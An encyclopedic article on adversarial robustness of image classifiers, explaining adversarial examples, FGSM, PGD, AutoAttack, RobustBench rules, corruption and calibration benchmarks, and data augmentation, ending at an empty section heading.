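# Adversarial robustness of image classifiers as a safety measure, and what data augmentation does for it

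## Adversarial examples, corrupted images and the terms used to score them

An image classifier is a program that takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, usually with a confidence attached. Nearly all image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of how far the network's output is from the right label. Each step is based on the loss's gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered, within a stated limit, to make the classifier mislabel it. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice.

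Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep returning the right label under such alterations. *PIXMIX* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) introduces a way of altering training images and groups adversarial robustness with four other "safety measures": accuracy on corrupted images, consistency across nearly identical images, calibrated confidence, and anomaly detection. The five scores use different images and calculations, and a classifier can do well on one and badly on another.

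### How the examples came to light

Spammers were already defeating learned filters in the early 2000s by padding their messages with innocent words. For deep networks that classify images, the discovery and the name "adversarial examples" come from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a network f classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

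minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is the straight-line length of the change. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so they approximated it. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the label l, adjusting the weighting until the network gave the wrong answer. They tested small networks for MNIST (28×28 grey images of handwritten digits), the 2012 photograph classifier AlexNet, and a car detector built on a network of about a billion parameters. The search succeeded on every image they tried in every network. One of their figures shows randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet labelled "ostrich" after barely visible changes.

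Small random changes do much less harm than adversarial ones. On one MNIST network, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (on a scale where black and white are 0 and 1) caused no errors, while adversarial changes averaging 0.058 reduced accuracy to zero. Even at a standard deviation of 1, when the digits were hardly readable, accuracy was 51%. Some adversarial examples built against one network also fooled others, so their effect was not limited to a single training run. The share that did so varied widely. Between two similar networks it was 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other. Examples built against a heavily regularised linear classifier fooled both of these networks nearly half the time, but with more than twice the distortion.

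*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the slow L-BFGS method with a single step, derived from an explanation of why adversarial examples exist. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x. Adding a change η shifts the sum by w·η. If no entry of η may exceed ε in magnitude, the most damaging change moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the sum by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The total shift therefore grows with n, even though the change to each input stays tiny. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 inputs, and a 224×224 one has 150,528. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum much less, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

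Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that common designs come close enough for the same trick to work, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes an image x to x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), where ε is the size of the change to each pixel, J is the loss, θ is the weights, y is the true label, and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. It takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary training, because backpropagation computes both gradients. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a large change equal to a quarter of the range from black to white, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. The paper's demonstration on GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, used ε =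 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. Later attacks search harder within the same kind of limit, including PGD (projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps) and AutoAttack (a fixed set of four attacks).

### Budgets, norms and robust accuracy

Szegedy and colleagues measured how small a change to an image could make a classifier mislabel it. Goodfellow and colleagues fixed the size of the change beforehand and counted the errors, and most scores today use this method. The fixed size is called the perturbation budget, ε. Interpreting it requires a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change to a whole image.

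The ℓ∞ norm measures a change to an image by the largest amount that any single pixel value moves. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and the attacker's limit, or budget, applies to each. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software then divides by 255, so papers write budgets as fractions such as 8/255. That budget lets an attacker move every value in the image by up to 8 steps at once. Attack software also clips the result to the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes, so a value of 250 can rise only to 255.

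| ℓ∞ budget | Share of the full range | A value of 120 may end between | ℓ2 length if all 3,072 values of a 32×32 image move fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.8% | 118 and 122 | 0.43 |
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 116 and 124 | 0.87 |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 112 and 128 | 1.74 |

The ℓ2 norm, which Szegedy and colleagues minimised, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. Limiting it restricts the total change but not how the attacker distributes that change across the image. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 on a 32×32 image, an attacker could change a single value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by a little over two of the 255 steps in their range. An ε under one norm therefore cannot be compared directly with an ε under the other.

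Both norms only roughly approximate what a person would fail to notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is invisible to most people, but it changes pixel values along sharp edges by far more than 8/255. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the ℓ∞ limit in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and named fuller notions of perceptual similarity as an important direction for later research.

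Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget, and robust error is 100% minus that. An image that the model misclassifies before the attack also counts as an error after it, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The documentation of RobustBench, a software library and public leaderboard, gives an example of a fully stated score: a CIFAR-10 model with 59.53% robust accuracy, evaluated with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Such a figure is an upper limit, because a better attack might have succeeded on some of the images where this one failed.

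Most of the numbers come from three datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, dog and car, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 classes, some of them hard to tell apart, such as its five kinds of tree (DeVries and Taylor, 2017, *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*). ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers commonly scale these photographs to 224×224 pixels.

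The error rate from guessing depends on the number of classes. According to Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the CIFAR-10 test set has exactly 1,000 images of each of its ten classes, so guessing at random, or answering "cat" every time, gives 90% error. On CIFAR-100, guessing gives 99% error. A classifier under attack can do worse than guessing because the attack pushes each image away from its true label. In one of Goodfellow's tests on the ten MNIST digits, a simple linear classifier reached 99.9% error. A robust error of 97% on CIFAR-10 therefore means that the attack succeeded almost completely, and a method that lowers the error to 92% still leaves the classifier worse than chance.

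### Average damage and the four companion scores

Most things that go wrong with a camera image have no opponent behind them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the two situations side by side. For a classifier f, an image x and its label y, they define

corruption robustness: the average, over corruptions c, of P(f(c(x)) = y)

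adversarial robustness: the minimum, over changes δ with ‖δ‖ smaller than a budget b, of P(f(x + δ) = y)

P is the probability, over the data, that the classifier answers correctly. Read literally, the adversarial line applies the same change δ to every image. In practice, attacks compute a separate δ for each image, which is an even harder test for the classifier.

Accuracy under random noise is an average over noise patterns, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst pattern. Suppose that, for every image, a classifier gives the right label under 999 of every 1,000 noise patterns of a certain size. Its average accuracy is 99.9%, but an attacker needs only the remaining pattern and can use the gradient to find it without trial and error. A classifier can therefore have high accuracy under noise and zero robust accuracy, as in the MNIST results of Szegedy and colleagues. A defence that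 fails against attacks can also still help with ordinary disturbances. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, which other researchers had already bypassed, made predictions substantially steadier under small disturbances of this kind. The benchmark paper *RobustBench* (2020) therefore has separate leaderboards for ℓ∞ attacks and common corruptions.

The usual corruption score comes from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by applying 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. The corruptions include sensor noise, motion blur, snow, fog, pixelation and JPEG compression. All classifiers are tested on the same images, with no damage tailored to a particular model. Researchers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, since the benchmark is meant to test damage that is new to the network. They compute the mean corruption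 error (mCE) by adding up a model's error rates over the five severities of each corruption, dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, and averaging the results over the 15 corruptions as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100. In the original table, the later, widely used ResNet-50 scored 76.7 and the compact network SqueezeNet 104.4. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) leaves out the division by AlexNet's errors on the CIFAR versions of the benchmark, so its CIFAR and ImageNet scores are not directly comparable. An mCE of 50 means that the model misclassified half the corrupted images on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet it means that the model made roughly half as many errors as AlexNet.

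Consistency is measured on sequences in which one image changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by sliding one pixel, tilting or growing brighter. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames on which the predicted label differs. For random noise, where the frames have no natural order, each frame is compared with the clean original instead. The mean flip rate (mFR) is the average over ten kinds of change, with each figure on ImageNet first divided by AlexNet's. Tables for CIFAR often label the average "mFR" even though it has not been divided in this way. The score ignores the true label, so a classifier that gave every image the same label would score zero, the best possible result.

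Calibration concerns the stated confidence. Of the images to which a classifier assigns 70% confidence, 70% should turn out right. The RMS calibration error (RMS is for root mean square) measures the departure from this:

√( average over confidence levels c of (share correct at confidence c − c)² )

Calibration error has to be estimated from a finite test set. In the AugMix experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues sorted the predictions by confidence, divided them into bins of 100, and measured the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct. They then took the square root of the average squared gap. A bin with 90% average confidence and 70 correct answers has a gap of 20 points. Low calibration error does not imply high accuracy, since a classifier that guessed at random among ten classes and always reported 10% confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated. Calibration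 error also depends on the test images. For networks with standard training, the average over four designs was 5.7% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 23.0% on corrupted ones, so calibration error should be reported with its test set, just as robust accuracy should be reported with its perturbation budget.

Anomaly detection is the task of distinguishing inputs that belong to none of a model's classes from those that do. The classifier, or a method built on it, gives each input an anomaly score, which is commonly higher when confidence in the top label is lower. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn anomaly scores higher than a randomly drawn ordinary image. It is 50% for random scores and 100% for perfect separation. For their PixMix scorecard, Hendrycks and colleagues averaged AUROC over seven sources of anomalies, including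 pure noise, textures, house numbers and photographs of places. It is the only one of their five measures on which a higher number is better, because they report the adversarial result as an error rate.

### Augmented images and adversarial training

Data augmentation means altering or mixing the training images so that the network trains on more varied examples. Random crops and left-right flips are so common that most comparisons treat them as the baseline. Five other methods appear often in the robustness literature, and most were designed mainly to improve clean accuracy.

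Cutout, introduced by DeVries and Taylor, blanks out a fixed-size square at a random place in each training image. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the square was 16×16 pixels. The method is meant to make the network use the whole image instead of a few informative details.

Mixup, from Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion:

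x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Each original label is a list of numbers, with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The mixing weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution. A 60/40 blend of a dog and a cat has the label 0.6 dog, 0.4 cat. Zhang and colleagues wanted the network's output to change linearly between training examples, with fewer erratic swings.

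CutMix (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) replaces a rectangle of one image with the matching patch of another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. Researchers are still examining how it affects reliability. *The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) examines this in networks that label every pixel of a street scene.

AutoAugment (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) automatically searches for combinations of standard image operations, such as rotation, shearing and colour changes, with a probability and a strength for each operation. It tries about 15,000 of these combinations, called policies, per dataset on small networks and keeps those with the best validation accuracy, so robustness does not affect the choice.

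AugMix sends copies of an image through three random chains of one to three operations each, averages the results with random weights, and blends that average with the original. The full method also adds a loss term that penalizes differences among the network's outputs for the original and two versions augmented this way.

All five methods produce their images without consulting the network in its current state. (AutoAugment does consult networks during its search, but the policy is fixed by the time the final model trains.) Adversarial training, by contrast, attacks the current network at every step and trains on the images that result. Mądry and colleagues gave it what is now the standard statement:

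min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes, for instance all those within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, L is the loss, and E is the average over images and labels. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that most raises the loss on an image. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights θ so that even the worst allowed change does little harm. If the inner loss were small for every image and every δ in S, no permitted attack could succeed. In practice a gradient attack only approximates the maximum, so the guarantee is weaker when the attack misses changes that would raise the loss further.

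Goodfellow and colleagues had already compared this idea with plain augmentation on MNIST. Without any defence, their network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. They then augmented the training images with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack's changes, which covers the region the attack searches. The error was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Training on FGSM examples, regenerated as the network changed, reduced the error to 17.9%. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so this last figure understates the error under stronger attacks. Random noise failed even against the one-step attack, and a stronger attack could only have increased the error.

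## How a gradient-based attack produces a robustness score

A robust accuracy depends on the classifier and the budget, but also on how well the attack searches.

### One signed step on a linear classifier

Take a classifier for 32×32 colour images that computes a single weighted sum of its 3,072 inputs and answers "cat" if the sum is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose that every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05 and that a certain picture of a cat gives a sum of 0.8. An attacker with a budget of 2/255 lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each change lowers the sum by only about 0.0004, but all 3,072 changes act in the same direction:

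3,072 × 0.05 × 2/255 ≈ 1.2

The sum falls from 0.8 to −0.4, and the label becomes "dog".

Now let a coin toss decide whether each input goes up or down by 2/255. Most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift (its standard deviation) grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√3,072 × 0.05 × 2/255 ≈ 0.02

The signed step is about 55 times as effective as noise of the same size. Only about one random pattern in half a million would lower the sum by even 0.1, an eighth of what the attacker needs. To shift the sum by 1.2 routinely, noise would have to move every input by about 111 of the 255 steps, which would ruin the picture.

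The gradient of a weighted sum with respect to its inputs is the list of weights, so one gradient computation gives the attacker all 3,072 signs. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the signed step on a linear model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. A step of ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%.

### From one step to many

A neural network has no fixed list of weights that describes its response to every image. Its gradient plays that role, but only close to the point where the attacker computes it. FGSM spends the whole budget on the gradient at the original image, even though the gradient may point elsewhere once the pixels have moved. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes the gradient again after each one:

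x⁰ = x + random noise within the budget

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and L is the loss. Π is the projection, which moves any pixel value outside the permitted range to the nearest value inside it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, that range runs from ε below the original value to ε above it, without going past black or white. Under the ℓ2 norm, the attack usually follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer.

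The table shows two of an image's 3,072 values over three steps. The budget of 8/255 and the step size of 2/255 come from Mądry and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10. The pixel values and confidences are invented.

| Stage | Value A (limits 112 and 128) | Value B (limits 242 and 255) | Confidence in "cat" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 120 | 250 | 92% | cat |
| Random start | 123 | 252 | 91% | cat |
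| After step 1 | 125 | 254 | 74% | cat |
| After step 2 | 127 | 255 | 55% | cat |
| After step 3 | 128 | 253 | 41% | dog |

Step 2 would take value B to 256, so the projection sets it to 255. Step 3 would take value A to 129, one past its limit, so the projection sets it to 128. Value B decreases in step 3 because the rest of the image has changed and the loss now rises when B gets darker. If the gradient at the original image pointed towards a brighter B, FGSM would have raised it to 255 and left it there.

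The classifier now mislabels an image within the budget, so this image counts as an error. If the attack had failed, an evaluator could have tried again from another random start. An image counts as an error if any attempt succeeds, so extra restarts can lower a model's robust accuracy but never raise it.

### How steps, restarts and the loss change the score

Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3 with increasing effort. Its clean accuracy was 98.8%.

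| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

The robustness score depends on the attack, even when the network and the perturbation budget stay the same. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, one network with 87.3% clean accuracy scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty.

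All these attacks are white-box: the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. Examples made against a different network do less damage. When Mądry and colleagues ran seven-step PGD on a separately trained copy of the CIFAR-10 network and tested the original on the resulting images, its accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 50.0% under the white-box attack. When the copy was trained only on ordinary images, the original's accuracy was 86.0%, just below its accuracy on unaltered images. A robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what access the attacker had.

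More computation eventually stops improving the attack. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the attacks ended at widely separated points with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack based only on the loss's gradient would do much better than PGD. This held up well for their own CIFAR-10 network, whose public version later scored 44.8% under a well-tuned PGD and 44.0% under a much broader set of attacks.

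It did not hold for every network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. A network computes a raw score z for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into confidences p that add up to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the true class y is

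(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ p_i · ∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i

When the network is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so the expression is also close to 0. Suppose the logits are 150 for "cat" and 20 for "dog". The confidence in "dog" is about e⁻¹³⁰, which is too small for single-precision arithmetic, so the computer stores it as zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, and the attack's step does not change the image. Dividing both logits by 10 gives 15 and 2, which leaves the label unchanged but makes the gradient large enough to use.

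One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests had 81.3% clean accuracy and still had 78.9% under PGD with cross-entropy loss, at each of the three step sizes they used. With the CW loss, which is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class, the same attack reduced accuracy to about 40%. This is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but following the gradient does not find them.

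The CW loss still changes when someone rescales the logits, so an extreme rescaling could defeat it too. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

The loss is −130/140 for logits of 150, 20 and 10, and −13/14 for logits of 15, 2 and 1, which is the same number. It is positive only when the predicted label is wrong, so raising it pushes the image towards misclassification.

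The step size made little difference for most networks but a large difference for a few. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε gave robust accuracies of 62.0%, 61.9% and 63.2%. For a model trained with feature scattering, the same steps gave 67.4%, 66.8% and 57.3%. Testing this second model only with the smaller steps would have overstated its robustness by about ten points, and another loss might have lowered the score further.

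### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

Auto-PGD, from the same paper, adjusts its step size as it runs so that early steps search broadly and later ones refine the best point found. It starts with steps of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole permitted range, and adds some of the previous movement to each new step as momentum. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it resumes from the best point found so far.

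Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, the most consistent fixed-step version gave an average robust accuracy of 54.8% and Auto-PGD gave 54.0%. With the DLR loss, the averages were 50.5% and 48.5%. Changing the loss lowered the average more than automating the step size did, although Auto-PGD also saves the researcher from choosing a step size.

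AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two attacks of other kinds:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** makes one run of 100 steps towards any wrong label.
- **Auto-PGD with targeted DLR** makes nine runs of 100 steps, each aimed at one of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes, while on ImageNet they are nine of 999.
- **FAB** (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. It treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as locally flat and moves towards it, again for nine targets. The attack succeeds if the change it finds fits within the budget.
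- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It alters square patches of the image at random and keeps the alterations that bring the classifier's scores closer to an error, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as robust only if all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein fixed every setting in advance for all datasets, models and norms, so a researcher who tests a new defence cannot weaken the test by picking a poor step size or too few steps. They presented AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. Unlike an adaptive attack, which a person designs for one model, it cannot exploit the peculiarities of a particular defence.

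The value of combining different attacks is clearest on unusual networks. Here are three of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results, all at a budget of 8/255 or very slightly less:

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model of Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Network with vanishing cross-entropy gradients | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
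| Network with abrupt jumps in its output | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On the first network, the three gradient-based attacks agreed to within half a point. On the second, cross-entropy failed almost completely, but the other attacks found the errors it missed. On the third, FAB fooled the network on none of the images it had classified correctly, while Square Attack, which uses no gradient, found most of the errors. Across all 49 models with non-random outputs, targeted DLR was the most dependable attack and never fell more than 12 points behind the best of the four. The largest shortfall was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square and 89 for cross-entropy.

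### What RobustBench accepts

The *RobustBench* leaderboard runs AutoAttack's four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier ones. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. The organisers restrict which classifiers may enter, because a fixed set of attacks gives comparable scores only if it works about equally well on every entry.

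An eligible classifier must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input. For example, a network that first rounds pixel values to a few levels has a zero gradient almost everywhere, which stops gradient attacks without necessarily removing the adversarial examples. The classifier must also be deterministic. If its output varies between runs, the gradients become noisy and the same image can be classified correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes. The classifier also must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image, because computing gradients through that process takes a lot of computation or is impractical.

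The organisers admit that these rules may bias the leaderboard, since some excluded defences could be sound. They preferred a narrower list with reliable scores and said they would relax the rules if a standard test for the excluded types appeared. Each entry also needs a public paper and, normally, the trained weights, so that the organisers can run the attack themselves.

Some eligible models are still hard to evaluate reliably. AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it should not beat attacks that do. When it does, the gradients are probably misleading. The network with abrupt jumps triggered this warning, and its accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when the organisers gave Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one. The leaderboard also lists the lowest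 accuracy that any known attack has reached on each model, and the organisers welcome new attacks from outsiders.

When the *RobustBench* paper came out, its CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard had 63 entries and its ImageNet one had 6. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 and 30, respectively, along with 38 for CIFAR-100 and 20 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2. None of the 98 CIFAR-10 models is from after 2024.

### Upper and lower bounds

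Every attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Computing the true value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving, image by image, that no change within the budget can alter the label, for example by calculating the range that each internal value could take. The two bounds can be close. For one MNIST network trained with certification in mind, Croce and Hein measured 93.96% under AutoAttack at ε = 0.3, and the proven lower bound was 93.32%, which left 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided. For most other models, especially those not trained with certification in mind, the proven bound is far below the true value, so *RobustBench* reports only upper bounds.

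### Plotting accuracy against the budget

An evaluator can also leave the budget open and look for the smallest change that makes each image fail, as Szegedy and colleagues did. In the linear example, the sum of 0.8 reaches zero when every input moves by 0.8 / (3,072 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0052, or about 1.3/255. Attacks that search for this distance are called minimum-norm attacks. FAB is one of them. If d(x) is the distance that an attack finds for an image x, then

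robust accuracy at budget ε = share of images with d(x) > ε

An image that the model misclassifies from the start has a distance of zero. If five images have distances of 0, 1.5, 5, 9 and 14, in units of 1/255, robust accuracy is 80% at a budget of 1/255, 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and zero from 14/255 upwards. One set of searches gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget, although every point on it is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

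The curve can also show that an attack failed. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who can change each one by 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so accuracy should be no better than chance at ε = 0.5 or above. Mądry and colleagues pointed to an earlier paper that tested only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, so the attack must have failed. Their own MNIST network, trained at ε = 0.3, kept most of its accuracy up to that budget and lost it sharply just beyond.

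Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, supplies a clear case of how much a single budget can hide. Durgule trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST (28×28 grey images of clothing), two of them adversarially, and tested them with 20-step PGD and three restarts:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
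| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

At ε = 0.1 the two adversarially trained networks are about two points apart, and at ε = 0.2 they are 60 points apart.

Durgule mainly asked whether the course of an attack reveals more about a network than the final result does. For 3,000 correctly classified images per model, Durgule recorded the loss at every PGD step, how closely successive gradients agreed in direction, and the step at which the label first became wrong. The average loss curves of the two adversarially trained networks were similar, ending at 0.39 and 0.44, and Durgule concluded that such curves do not reliably reveal robustness. The evidence for this is weak, because the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks also had similar accuracy, and the 60-point accuracy gap appeared only at ε = 0.2.

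The finding on gradient direction is better supported. At the first step, the average agreement between successive gradients (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, though their accuracies at that budget were almost equal. Consistent gradients are therefore a poor guide to how many images survive the attack. Durgule found that the step at which an image first failed separated the models best, which is unsurprising because an image that never fails counts towards robust accuracy by definition. The study used one small architecture and did not run AutoAttack.

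### Minimum-norm ensembles in 2026

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combined seven minimum-norm attacks into an alternative to AutoAttack. One is a version of Auto-PGD that shrinks its budget after each success and widens it after each failure. They ran the attacks on 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. For every image, they kept the smallest successful change that any attack found. They used these distances to build a curve, the attack frontier, which shows how far the attacks together could lower a model's accuracy at each budget.

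Running everything on every new model would take too much compute, so the researchers used 17 of the models to choose a smaller combination. They repeatedly added whichever attack, restart or longer run moved the result furthest toward the frontier per extra query (one forward or backward pass through the network). They settled on three versions, which use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and tested them on the 13 models they had held back.

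Over the whole curve, the largest combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 held-back models under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers chose its attacks to do well on this measure. They also had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by running it at ten budgets and joining the points with straight lines.

At the standard budgets alone, the new combination gave robust accuracy no higher than AutoAttack's on all 13 ℓ2 models, and 1.5 points lower on average. Under ℓ∞ it did so on only 5 models, and AutoAttack gave the lower robust accuracy by an average of 0.2 points. The study gives no reason to distrust AutoAttack's ℓ∞ scores at a fixed budget, which are the kind most commonly quoted. The ℓ2 scores on ImageNet look less secure, since one model's robust accuracy fell from 20.3% under AutoAttack to 15.5% under the new combination.

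The ranking of the models also depends on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues repeated AutoAttack at different ℓ2 budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and under ℓ∞ all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. One ImageNet model led another by 53.9% to 45.2% at 4/255 but fell behind it at larger budgets. This was the only such reversal they observed above the standard budget under ℓ∞, so most ℓ∞ rank changes seem to happen at smaller budgets.

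The Defense Optimality Index ranks models without requiring a choice of budget. It is a percentage that compares the area under each model's curve with the area for an imaginary best defence, whose distance for each image is the largest that any tested model achieved. A model's score therefore depends on which other models are tested, and it averages over budgets that may matter very differently to a user.

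The curves make it possible to reject a weak model with fewer queries, because more queries can only lower a curve. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an older model's curve after 12,000, further attacks on the new model cannot change that ranking. The method's main weakness is that all seven algorithms rely on gradients. It includes no gradient-free attack like Square Attack, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it does not faithfully evaluate models that obscure their gradients.

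### What one norm leaves out

A curve for one norm covers every budget but only one way of measuring change. Scionis and colleagues also tested models under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many places in the image have changed. Both allow large changes in a few places, which a small ℓ∞ budget forbids. Their AutoAttack results for four CIFAR-10 models were:

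| Norm used in adversarial training | ℓ1, ε = 12 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 9.1% | 64.2% | 66.5% |
| ℓ1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |
| ℓ0 | 0.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

The first model ranked highest of the 20 on the ℓ∞ version of the index, but 16th under ℓ2 and 14th under ℓ1. The last model ranked highest under ℓ0 but failed on every image at the standard ℓ∞ budget. Training against three norms together gave a more even result, but a much lower ℓ∞ score than the ℓ∞ specialist's.

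An attacker can choose whichever kind of change works best, so an average over norms makes a model look safer than it is. For the ℓ∞-trained model in the table, the average of the three scores is 46.6% and the worst is 9.1%. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models tested under several norms. The size of these gaps depends on the budget chosen for each norm, and there is no agreed way to decide which ℓ1 budget is as severe as an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

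These norms are a poor measure of rotations, colour shifts, printed patches and one-pixel shifts of the whole photograph. *RobustBench* describes resistance to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and warns that a good score does not guarantee a model is safe to deploy.

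## Published robustness claims that were attacked again

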